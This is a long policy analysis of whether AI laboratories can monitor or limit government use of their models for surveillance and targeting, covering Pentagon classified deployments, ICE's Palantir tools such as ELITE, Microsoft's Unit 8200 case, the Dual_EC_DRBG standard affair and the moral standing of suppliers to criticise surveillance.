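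A cleared engineer working alongside analysts can ask where a table came from and under what authority the agency collected it, which no classifier can do. OpenAI promises cleared engineers on site and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The agency controls what they see, because it decides who has a need to know. The engineers are also there to help the agency get results, which may make them slow to question its work.

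An engineer who found a breach could report it within the government or to a colleague with the right clearance. Telling the public or an uncleared executive could be a crime. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke its terms, but the people who make that decision might be unable to learn the facts or explain them to anyone else.

OpenAI announced these safeguards before they were settled. Days later its head of US national security policy, Connie LaRossa, said their terms "are still being negotiated", and The Decoder reported a three-month period for working out the technical mechanisms. Because the contract's oversight section is redacted, outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI's right to verify allows it to do.

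### What the other suppliers have disclosed

| | Ordinary commercial service | Claude on classified networks | OpenAI on classified networks, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The laboratory or its cloud provider | Amazon Web Services, with Palantir's software | Cloud servers only |
| Who can read requests | Laboratory staff, within its privacy terms | The agency and its contractors; not Anthropic | Some access for cleared OpenAI staff; extent unpublished |
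| Automatic screening | Can flag and block | Scores risk, cannot block | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Changes to the model | At the laboratory's discretion | New version only, after Pentagon testing | OpenAI claims full control of its safeguards |
| Withdrawal | Immediate | No means of switching it off | By terminating the contract |

Too little information is public to give Google or xAI a column. When Google reached its classified deal in April, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes this alongside a statement that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The quoted condition could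 apply to surveillance as well as weapons, which would make surveillance acceptable with human oversight. Neither Turner's criticism nor the statement shows whether Google can see any of the Pentagon's requests. xAI appears to have published nothing about monitoring on classified networks.

On the public record, OpenAI has claimed the most oversight and Anthropic has admitted to having almost none. OpenAI may have less than it claims, because it described its access in a post defending an unpopular deal, while Anthropic described its own under oath, in a case where its opponent could contradict it.

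### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. It killed an estimated 120 children, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the total death toll at 175 or more. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, was using Maven, which included Claude, to help identify possible targets. The command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

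In June, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in the Iran school strike. He replied, "We don't know exactly how these models were used" (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). He also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

It is hard to see how he could be sure of the second point without knowing the first. He may have relied on Maven's design or what the Pentagon had told him. Neither would show whether the officer who approved the target had time to check it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of military AI, told Bloomberg that fast targeting could reduce human approval to a "rubber stamp". The Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, also could not confirm that a person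 approves every strike. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility. Hegseth said in March that it was still investigating and that American forces "never target civilians", and Central Command declined to discuss whether AI had a role. Manson and Chang report that the investigation was still open in June. According to Amnesty International USA, the Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). As Maven's supplier, Palantir may have seen more than Anthropic did, but it has an obvious interest in the answer. Outsiders have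 no access to the system's logs.

Minab tested Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons. A breach of its limit on surveillance would be harder to discover. Journalists knew within hours that something terrible had happened at the school and could start asking what caused it. A search of purchased phone records causes no visible injury, so nothing would prompt them to ask about it.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

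Microsoft had a much better view of a military customer, because it hosted the customer's data on its commercial cloud, Azure. In May 2025, after employee protests, it announced that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry ran on other companies' clouds.

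On 6 August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA, had been storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. The report drew on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside both the company and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had cut off certain storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

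Microsoft promises customers that it will not open their files, so its investigators worked from the company's own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents. These showed that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services, but could not show what was in the recordings. Smith credited The Guardian with having sources who knew things Microsoft could not learn because of its privacy commitments.

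Microsoft presumably held many of the same records in May, when it found nothing. The storage figures may have meant little until someone alleged what was being stored, or the company may not have looked very hard at a valued customer until the press forced it to. The Guardian also reported that executives worried some employees in Israel had not been fully open about what they knew. If they were right, a laboratory could have the same problem with its cleared staff, since the people closest to a customer may be the least inclined to report on it.

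The cut-off had limited effect. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, well before Microsoft acted, and the newspaper's sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Still, Microsoft held a military intelligence customer to a rule against mass surveillance, which few suppliers have done publicly. A laboratory whose model runs on a classified American network would find such a rule harder to enforce. It might not see even the usage records that Microsoft had, and anyone who told a journalist how the model was being used would risk prison.

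### Reasons not to look

A laboratory that discovers a breach must either confront the customer or tolerate the breach. If it confronts the Pentagon, it could lose the contract and, since the D.C. Circuit's ruling, might be designated a supply chain risk. If it tolerates the breach, its public assurances become false. A laboratory that cannot see the customer's requests avoids this choice and can truthfully say that it knows of no violation. A laboratory therefore has a commercial reason to accept terms that keep it ignorant, even if nobody at the company thinks of the terms that way.

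Anthropic advertised Claude's use for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, so it knew the general kinds of work involved. But it lacked the knowledge of particular cases that it would have needed to enforce its rules. Other suppliers will have noticed that asking about such cases carries a risk, because the Pentagon cited the Maduro query as grounds for distrust.

Suppliers also have reasons to monitor how their models are used. A scandal could drive away employees and customers, and OpenAI presumably sought monitoring rights partly for that reason. The agencies have a legitimate reason to refuse, because a company that could read every request from military intelligence would be an attractive target for foreign spies, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

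The Pentagon's position on supplier control appeared inconsistent in early 2026. Michael's memo treated Anthropic's supposed ability to interfere with Claude as a threat. During the same week, the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, which says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and can update them. Unless the contract gives OpenAI less control than that phrase suggests, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the kind of technical control that it called dangerous in Anthropic's case.

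### Leaving the checking to government

Perhaps no vendor should check an intelligence agency. Government inspectors have clearances and legal powers to demand records, they answer to public institutions, and they earn nothing from the contract. A company's staff have no public mandate to decide whether an officer's search was proper. Amodei accepted part of this argument when he told Bloomberg that policy has to be left "in the hands of the military decision makers".

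Wei and Shu (2026) go further in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, proposing that the state control the logs, the choice of model version, the limits on use and the final approval of any action, with commercial models as replaceable parts. Every request would pass through a government-owned layer that records the model used, the prompt, the rules it triggered and what people did next. An inspector could then reconstruct events without the supplier's help. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it. It would also give the institution under inspection control of the logs and limits, so it would protect the public only if the inspectors were independent of the officers who run the system.

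Inspectors also work mainly from the law. An inspector might not see a lawful search as a problem, even if it breaks a supplier's stricter term, unless someone complained about the contract, and the supplier has the most reason to complain. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote after the Pentagon deal that people should not have to "rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) calls the American reliance on contracts to govern military AI "flexible yet profoundly inadequate".

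A supplier could combine the two kinds of checking by asking for contract terms that require the agency to keep full logs and to send a classifier's alerts to an inspector with the authority to read them. The supplier would never see the secret material, and the inspector would have a written limit to apply. Claude's government version already recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not read, but it is not publicly known whether anyone in the government read them.

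## Immigration enforcement and models supplied through other companies

Immigration officers mostly work outside classified networks, so secrecy law hides less of what they do with AI. A laboratory that wants to limit their surveillance faces another obstacle, because officers may use its model through another company's software that doesn't carry the laboratory's name. The main agencies, both part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), are Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which polices the borders and ports of entry.

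### Whom a ban on "domestic surveillance" protects

A ban on domestic surveillance could protect everyone inside the country or only Americans. The difference matters a great deal for ICE, which looks for non-citizens living in the United States. If the ban protects everyone, a supplier could not help ICE find people whom immigration judges have ordered deported, although finding them is part of the job Congress gave the agency. If it protects only Americans, ICE could use a model to trace millions of people to their homes. A contract with ICE that used the phrase "US persons and nationals" from OpenAI's Pentagon agreement would protect few of the people ICE is trying to find.

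It is also hard for non-citizens to object. Mackler's *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (2026) argues that constitutional protections are weakest for them and that courts defer most to the government in their cases. She expects tools built for immigration enforcement to be used on citizens too, as watchlists and shared databases were after 2001. The history she cites shows that such tools can spread, not that any particular one will, though software that finds a non-citizen's address can find a citizen's just as easily.

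ICE already collects information on people it has no power to deport. In April 2026 its acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that the agency keeps records on some people it meets but never arrests (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE denies having a protester database*). He denied that ICE has a database of protesters, but said that at protests involving alleged crimes it identifies people whom officers reasonably suspect of breaking federal law. Civil liberties lawyers replied that this category would be very wide, because officials have described filming agents as a possible crime.

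A couple in Maine told Joffe-Block they had felt the effects. In January, Xenia Pantos was driving a car that belonged to their spouse, Carly Williams, and stopped for a few minutes to watch agents at work. Hours later, a man who said he was from DHS phoned Williams and warned that people who did this were going onto a domestic terrorism watchlist. In March, a border officer questioned the couple about the same car, although they were travelling in a different one. The officer may only have been looking at vehicle registrations. DHS declined to comment on the couple's account.

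### What the DHS inventories list

Federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. DHS released its latest on 28 January 2026, and Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) gives these counts:

| | All of DHS | CBP | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI uses listed | 238 | 83 | 51 |
| Of which law enforcement | 86 | 49 | 29 |

ICE's total number of AI uses had nearly doubled in a year. MeriTalk, a trade publication, counted 209 active uses across the department, which leaves about 30 that were not active. The figures are a poor guide to what the agencies buy from frontier laboratories, because each use counts once regardless of its size, and many involve facial recognition or other AI that doesn't need a language model.

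DHS also rates the impact of each use. Under White House rules, a use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency must then test the system, assess its effects, monitor it for harm and offer a way to appeal. Some uses, including many in law enforcement, are presumed to be high-impact, but the department's own officials can override that presumption. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, counted 55 high-impact uses, 134 that were not, and 49 that DHS had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. The department therefore exempted 49 of the 104 uses that were rated or presumed high-impact.

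DHS updated the inventory in July, three months after the deadline for putting the safeguards in place. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the missing information on safeguards. But CBP lowered the rating of an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier description of the app's safeguards. ICE moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status, which can exempt a system from the minimum requirements. It also retired two high-impact tools. The Hurricane Score had rated since 2019 how likely non-citizens were to abscond while their cases were pending, and the other tool screened job applicants' résumés. FedScoop gave no new totals for ICE or CBP.

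Past inventories were unreliable. Records that Mackler cites show ICE running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public list had 23. *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security* (Shah, 2025) found that the previous inventory often left out the companies behind a tool. The department also omits uses it considers sensitive. A laboratory's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it supplies nothing.

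### Palantir's tip-processing tool

ICE has used a Palantir tool to sort tips from the public since 2 May 2025. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a language model writes a short English summary of each online tip, whatever the tip's language, and suggests a case category from a fixed list. An analyst then reviews the tip. DHS describes the models as "commercially available" and says nobody trained them further on agency data. It names Palantir as the vendor but does not name the models' developer.

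DHS rated the tool "not high-impact", which is reasonable if analysts read every tip in full and ignore the model's suggestion when it is wrong. But the department says it wants staff to act faster on tips that the model suggests putting in urgent categories, so the model affects whom ICE looks at first. If the model turned a neighbour's vague suspicion into a summary that sounded certain, a hurried analyst might not go back to the original tip.

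### ELITE

Palantir also supplies ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, which went into operation on 7 June 2025. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* entry describes it as a clerical tool. Officers used to spend a long time extracting addresses from rap sheets and warrants, which often record them untidily. Language models now extract the addresses and put them in a standard format. ELITE attaches them to leads, which are files on people ICE may want to arrest, and officers decide which leads to pursue. ELITE also uses data from ICE's Enforcement Integrated Database. DHS says it uses the language models only to extract addresses, and again calls them commercially available without naming them.

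Journalists and witnesses have described something much larger. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which drew on internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony, reports that ELITE maps possible deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services. Officers have also used the map to find "target rich" areas, according to *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026).

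Palantir told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that ICE uses its ELITE tool for "prioritized enforcement", to find the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders. EFF points to testimony in Oregon that agents used ELITE to decide where to conduct sweeps, and to a leaked user guide that explains how to switch off the filters and display every target in a special operation. The officer's testimony, given under oath, is better evidence of how agents use the tool than Palantir's letter, though it may describe practice in only one region.

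DHS presumed ELITE to be high-impact and then decided that it was not, reasoning that its output is only address data and that officers check it. This may fairly describe the language model's part. It is much less convincing for the whole tool, because a map that helps officers choose a neighbourhood to raid obviously affects the people who live there. The rating depends on whether "the AI" means the model or the system Palantir built around it.

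The officers' checks may also be weaker than the rating assumes. Five ICE officials told The Intercept that ELITE comes installed on every deportation officer's phone, and one said new recruits could open it before they had full background clearance. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) adds that the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires for ELITE.

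The data available to Palantir's systems has been growing:

- **Medicaid records.** In January 2026 health officials sent ICE data on millions of people, including some in the country legally, which went beyond what a judge had allowed. ICE passed the data to Palantir, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. A separate dataset that ICE received on refugees in Minnesota included US citizens.
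- **Data-broker records.** ICE agreed to pay LexisNexis millions of dollars for data and appears to want it in a Palantir system, as Cox (2026), in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, reports.
- **Voter records.** In July, data on voters in six states was "pending Palantir entry" into ELITE, according to an internal report obtained by a legal group and described by Knutson (2026), in *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show*. Nearly all registered voters are citizens. Whether Palantir went on to enter the data is not known.

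Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues could not determine from the public record whether ELITE complies with federal law on matching personal data between agencies. That law can require the agencies to have a formal agreement and to notify the people affected before officials act against them. A laboratory that had sold its model for "any lawful use" would have the same difficulty, and would probably have to take the agency's word that the use was lawful.

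### Which laboratories supply these agencies

In March 2024 DHS announced trials of generative AI with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. ICE's investigative arm was to test a model for searching and summarising investigators' reports. Other trials covered local disaster planning and the training of immigration officers. techyes noted that government auditors had recently found that a DHS project used no AI, although the department had claimed it did. The trials show that all three companies were willing to work with DHS at the time, but they are not evidence of what any of them supplies now.

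The clearest later link is to OpenAI. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the résumé-screening tool, which ICE started using that January and had retired by July, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. ICE used the tool to score job applicants rather than to conduct surveillance, and it is unclear whether the agency bought the model from OpenAI or through another company.

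| Supplier | Known link to ICE or CBP | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 in ICE's résumé screening, retired by July 2026 | Whether the sale was direct |
| Anthropic | Said in January 2026 that it had no ICE contracts | Whether another company has supplied Claude to ICE |
| Google, xAI | None in the entries described here | Whether they supply either agency, directly or not |
| Microsoft | Azure translation for ICE interviews | Which model does the translating |
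| Palantir | Tip processing and ELITE for ICE; says it does not currently work with CBP | Whose language models it uses |

Some inferences from this table about which models agencies use would be unsafe. Palantir supplied Claude to the Pentagon, but it can use several companies' models, so this does not show that Claude is used to read ICE's warrants. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure but also has its own translation software, so an agency that uses Microsoft for translation is not necessarily using OpenAI's models. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that Claude was in extensive use at the Pentagon and "other national security agencies", a phrase that may or may not include parts of DHS.

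### Anthropic's refusals to law enforcement contractors

In September 2025 two senior officials complained to the news site Semafor that Anthropic had refused to let contractors working for federal law enforcement use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic would not make an exception to its policy. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use*, names the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE among the agencies affected. The refusals caused problems because Claude, available to contractors through Amazon's government cloud, was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top secret work.

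The officials worried that Anthropic was enforcing its rules selectively, based on its politics, and that it kept the wording vague so it could interpret them broadly. The second complaint has some merit, since the policy did not define what "domestic surveillance" meant in law enforcement. OpenAI's policy at the time banned "unauthorized monitoring", which implied that legally authorised monitoring was allowed.

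The officials did not give enough evidence to show that Anthropic applied its policy selectively for political reasons. They would need an example of Anthropic approving a similar request from an agency or administration it liked better, and Semafor's account includes none. Albergotti also reports that the policy had long been in effect, which counts against the idea that Anthropic devised it for this administration. The officials were anonymous and wanted the product, and Anthropic declined to comment, so neither side's version has been tested much.

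Four months later, during ICE's crackdown in Minneapolis, Amodei told NBC News that Anthropic had no contracts with ICE. Storyboard18, which relayed the interview, also reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed the same events in a message to employees. The following month, President Trump issued an order against using Anthropic's products, and a court later blocked the order. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies seem to have said publicly what became of the contractors' requests. The contractors may have moved to a laboratory with looser rules, since OpenAI, Google and xAI all had government offerings by then.

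### Responsibility from laboratory to agency

A laboratory's policy can bind an intermediary such as Palantir, which has to agree to terms before it can use a commercial model. The contractors in Semafor's account evidently thought Anthropic's rules bound them, because they asked for permission. As at the Pentagon, a laboratory's rules bind ICE only if Palantir passes them on. The agreements behind ELITE and the tip tool are not public. 404 Media reports that Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, is suing to obtain ICE's contracts and communications with Palantir. Even those records might not include Palantir's agreement with whoever makes the model.

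Outsiders can't tell which rules apply without knowing that company's name. Anthropic's published policy would probably prohibit extracting addresses for arrests. OpenAI's would require the company's approval, and xAI's would probably allow it if it was lawful. If Palantir is using a model with freely downloadable weights, the developer may have no continuing role.

The laboratory is badly placed to notice a breach. It can look for suspicious patterns when someone uses its own service, and *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described several cases of governments using Claude to spy on people. Inside ELITE, however, the model's task is to find the address in a warrant, which a court clerk might also ask it to do. The request would not reveal that the address was going onto a map of places to raid, and if the model runs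 on Palantir's systems, the laboratory may not see the request at all.

Palantir knows far more, because it built the map. It told EFF that it keeps "indelible" audit logs and treats its legal duties as only a minimum. When EFF asked what reports of misuse it had received and what it had changed as a result, Palantir gave no specific examples. Palantir also stresses that its customers control their own data. Knutson thinks the voter records undermine this claim, because ICE was waiting for Palantir to enter them. A contractor can load data on a customer's instructions without legally controlling it, but it would know what kind of data it was loading. ICE pays Palantir, so Palantir has its own reason not to object.

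ICE knows the most and has had trouble keeping track of its own data. After it was supposed to have deleted the improper Medicaid file, a search found that half a dozen users still had copies. The states suing the government asked how officials had made sure that Palantir deleted its copy, and were told that staff had removed the file from a Microsoft Teams chat. The public learned of this through the states' lawsuit, and of ELITE's wider use through a leak and an officer's testimony, with no supplier raising the alarm in either case.

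Selling through Palantir weakens one part of a laboratory's conflict of interest, because a laboratory that does not know ICE is using its model can hardly bend its rules to please ICE. But it does know that Palantir serves agencies like ICE, and it might lose Palantir's business with all of them if its rules are strict. Government pressure can also reach a laboratory that sells through another company, as it did when officials complained about Anthropic's refusals to contractors. The laboratory still has an interest in loose rules, and that interest is harder for the public to see. An executive can truthfully say that the company has no contract with ICE while ICE uses its model every day. No public evidence shows that this is true of Anthropic, but Amodei's statement does not rule it out.

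Albergotti raises an objection to holding the laboratory responsible at all. An agency that buys Microsoft Office does not have to worry about whether it may use Excel to track weapons, and few people would blame Microsoft if it did. The comparison works badly for a supplier that publishes rules on surveillance, because those rules protect very few people if they lapse whenever a reseller is involved.

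A refusal by the laboratory might still change little. ICE awarded Palantir a contract for ImmigrationOS, a related enforcement platform, without competition, arguing that the need was urgent and that only Palantir could meet it. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues warn that an agency's dependence on one supplier can become the excuse for more such awards. The language model is much easier to replace than Palantir, since many models can pull an address out of a warrant. If one laboratory withdrew, Palantir could probably switch to another's model and keep ELITE running. For the same reason, a laboratory that enforced its policy here would lose only a small sale that it could easily replace.

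## Whether a supplier has standing to set surveillance norms

Laboratories try to influence surveillance through what they publish, as well as by choosing what to sell. They write rules for customers, accuse foreign governments of abuses and advise legislators. A common objection is that a company with spy agencies among its customers has no standing to tell others what surveillance is acceptable.

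The claim that a supplier lacks standing to set surveillance norms could be about its credibility (nobody should believe it), what philosophers call moral standing (it is in no position to blame others for surveillance), or political authority (it has no right to decide what a state may do). A conflict of interest does the most damage to credibility. It matters least to political authority, because a laboratory that sold nothing to the state would have no public mandate either.

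### Credibility and the Dual_EC_DRBG affair

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes encryption standards for civilian US government agencies, and companies around the world adopt them. By law, NIST must consult the NSA when it writes them. The NSA has deep expertise in codes, but part of its job is to break them, so it can benefit when a standard has a weakness that nobody else has noticed.

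In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating numbers that look random. Computers make secret keys from such numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can defeat most of the encryption that depends on them. The NSA had contributed two of the four methods, including Dual_EC_DRBG.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number called its state. At each step it multiplies P by the state and takes a new state from the result. It then multiplies Q by the new state and outputs most of the digits of that result. Reversing such a multiplication is practically impossible, so an outsider who sees the output can't recover the state.

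But suppose that whoever chose the two points knows a number d for which P = dQ. An output is the new state times Q, so multiplying it by d gives the new state times P, from which the generator takes its next state. That person can then predict every later number. The output leaves out 16 binary digits, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

The NSA had supplied the points P and Q, and cryptographers pointed out this possible trapdoor in 2005. In response, NIST let users generate their own points, but it recommended the NSA's and required them in products submitted for its certification. In 2006 researchers also found that the output was slightly biased. Discarding more digits would have removed the bias and, as it turned out, made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA said this change was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that.

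After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 revealed an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption, NIST asked outside experts to review what had happened. Their findings appear in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. One of the experts, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, but found that NIST had believed in good faith that there was none. A NIST employee told the reviewers that NIST had asked whether a trapdoor existed, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. In Felten's view, standardising the algorithm would have been a mistake even if the NSA were innocent, because the appearance of a trapdoor discouraged people from using the standard.

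*Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in BSafe, a toolkit that other firms used to add encryption to their products. That was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue in the previous year. A Pentagon award is a tiny share of a large laboratory's revenue, so it gives the laboratory far less reason to give way than RSA had. But RSA took the NSA's money even though it had helped to defeat the agency's plan in the 1990s for a chip that would have enabled spying on computers and phones. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 therefore does not guarantee that it will still refuse in 2030.

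RSA "categorically" denied having made a secret contract to use a generator it knew to be flawed. It said it had chosen the generator in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and that customers could always choose another. When doubts arose in 2007, it said, it relied on NIST to settle them. EFF called this a non-denial because RSA did not dispute the core of the report. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre that Felten directed, thought RSA probably had not known of the flaw when it signed. But the centre said RSA's statement did not explain why the company kept the generator as its default after 2007, since NIST had never recommended a default. Several current and former RSA employees told Menn that government officials had misled the company.

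RSA relied on NIST, which relied on the NSA. According to a longer version of Menn's report in the Lincoln Daily News, the NSA won NIST's approval by citing the algorithm's early use inside the government. NIST then hesitated to change the algorithm partly because the Pentagon was already using it. Each organisation could cite another's confidence in the algorithm, but nobody had made the NSA show how it had chosen P and Q.

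NIST advised against using the algorithm in September 2013 and dropped it from the draft standard the following April. NIST (2015) then set out wider reforms. It would publish every comment on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law forbade it. It put another $6 million into its cryptography work so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself, created an appeals procedure, and began to revise its written agreement with the NSA. The conflict remained because the law still required NIST to consult the NSA, but the reforms made undue deference easier to spot and gave NIST the staff it needed to reject the NSA's advice. NIST later used open competition, which the reviewers had favoured, to choose encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Wide adoption of those standards since 2024 suggests that NIST recovered much of the trust it had lost.

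A party with a conflict of interest can still give good advice. In the 1970s the NSA improved part of an earlier encryption standard, and NIST still approves the other number generator that the NSA contributed in 2006. But it is hard for an outsider to tell the good advice from the bad. Cryptographers spotted the danger in Dual_EC_DRBG long before any leak confirmed it because NIST had published the whole algorithm.

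By the same reasoning, a laboratory's conflict of interest matters little when others can check its claims. If Anthropic warns that a model can turn purchased location records into a list of protesters' names, any competent researcher can test the claim. But outsiders cannot check a laboratory's assurances about its own contracts without seeing the wording. When someone asked OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan for the wording of the Pentagon agreement, she replied that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language". Alan Rozenshtein, the former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI might know its limits are hollow and want them for publicity, or might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. It is also possible that the limits are sound and the wording is merely secret. As in NIST's case, OpenAI's honesty matters less than whether the arrangement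 would expose a dishonest company or agency.

### Hypocrisy and complicity

A person can make a correct criticism and still lack the standing to make it. In 2003 Israel's ambassador to Britain told BBC radio that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting Israeli civilians. In *Casting the First Stone*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2006) thought that Israel was not in a position to condemn such attacks.

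Cohen distinguished two ways to challenge a critic without denying the offence. One is to say "Look who's talking", meaning that the critic has done something similar or worse. The other is to say "You're involved in it yourself", meaning that the critic had a part in the act being criticised, such as ordering it or selling the weapons for it. Neither retort makes the criticism false, and people who had no part in the act can still make the same criticism.

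R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocrisy is wrong because it treats people as unequal. People who blame others take on a duty to examine their own conduct just as strictly. Hypocrites neglect that duty and so claim a protection from criticism that they deny to everyone else.

Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, argues that involvement in a wrong doesn't in itself remove a person's standing to blame others for it. He imagines Jonas, a Nazi camp commander who secretly opposes the regime. To keep up appearances, Jonas has to order a guard to raise the alarm if prisoners escape, and he picks the guard he thinks most likely to show mercy. The guard raises the alarm and the prisoners die. Todd thinks Jonas may still blame the guard, despite having given the order, whereas a sincere Nazi commander could not. Jonas is committed to the values that condemn the act,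 which for Todd means accepting those values and being at least somewhat motivated to act on them. On this view, past misconduct and involvement count against a critic's standing only as evidence that this commitment is missing.

These accounts are about people, and Todd is mainly interested in who is entitled to feel indignant. A company has no feelings, so only part of the theory applies to it. But people can judge a laboratory's commitment from what it sells, what it refuses to sell and how it treats its own customers.

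### OpenAI's reports on surveillance linked to China

OpenAI publishes regular reports on accounts it has banned for misuse. In February 2025 it described accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that monitored social media for talk of protests in Western countries. The users claimed the tool's findings went to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025, four months after receiving its Pentagon award, OpenAI described a user, apparently connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records.

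Accusing OpenAI of hypocrisy is a weak reply to its criticism of the Uyghur proposal, because no public evidence shows a US agency using its models to track an ethnic minority, and the March 2026 wording of its Pentagon contract forbids deliberate domestic surveillance of US persons. The accusation is stronger when applied to OpenAI's criticism of the social media tool. From Beijing's perspective, that tool monitored foreigners abroad, and US agencies also collect foreigners' messages on a huge scale. The published limits in OpenAI's Pentagon contract do not protect those foreigners. If OpenAI objects to any state monitoring political speech in other countries, it must also object when its own customer does so.

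OpenAI could reply that what matters is the purpose of the monitoring and the legal checks on it. President Biden's 2022 order barred US agencies from intercepting communications to suppress dissent, though a later president can revoke such an order. American courts also rule against the government. In August 2026, Anthropic won a judgment against the Pentagon in California, which a Chinese company could hardly expect to win against China's army. These differences justify treating the two countries' agencies differently in general.

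US oversight covers some surveillance programmes less well than others. Collection under Executive Order 12333 and purchases of location data happen without a judge's approval, and few people learn enough about either to sue. A supplier that relies on US oversight to defend its sales should therefore be able to say what oversight applies to the work its model is used for.

Wallace's standard is harder for OpenAI to meet, because it requires the company to examine its own customers as strictly as strangers. Neither of the 2025 cases involved a US agency. An innocent explanation is that the reports cover users who break OpenAI's rules, and an agency with OpenAI's approval is not breaking them. But a critic would want OpenAI to examine the approval itself. OpenAI's July 2026 principles for approved agencies bring it closer to a common standard, but the company has not promised to tell the public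 if an agency breaks them.

Todd's test gives a more mixed result. Selling to the Pentagon doesn't in itself show that OpenAI doesn't care about privacy, and the stricter wording it obtained in March 2026 is evidence of a commitment to privacy. But OpenAI had first signed without that wording and asked for it only after a public outcry, which suggests that the commitment was not very strong.

Anthropic and Google publish similar reports on misuse, so the same questions apply to them. Anthropic lets selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, which makes the social media tool as awkward for Anthropic as it is for OpenAI. But Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms at great commercial risk, which is better evidence of commitment than anything OpenAI has done. xAI is harder to accuse of hypocrisy because its policy leaves nearly everything to the law and commits it to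 few principles it could violate, but that is no reason to prefer its rules.

Cohen's point about involvement would matter more if a US agency misused a model. If a laboratory had agreed to "any lawful use" and then condemned a lawful but abusive search, it would invite the reply that it had provided the means. A laboratory whose customer broke an agreed ban on such searches would be closer to Jonas, and could condemn the search while acknowledging its own part in it.

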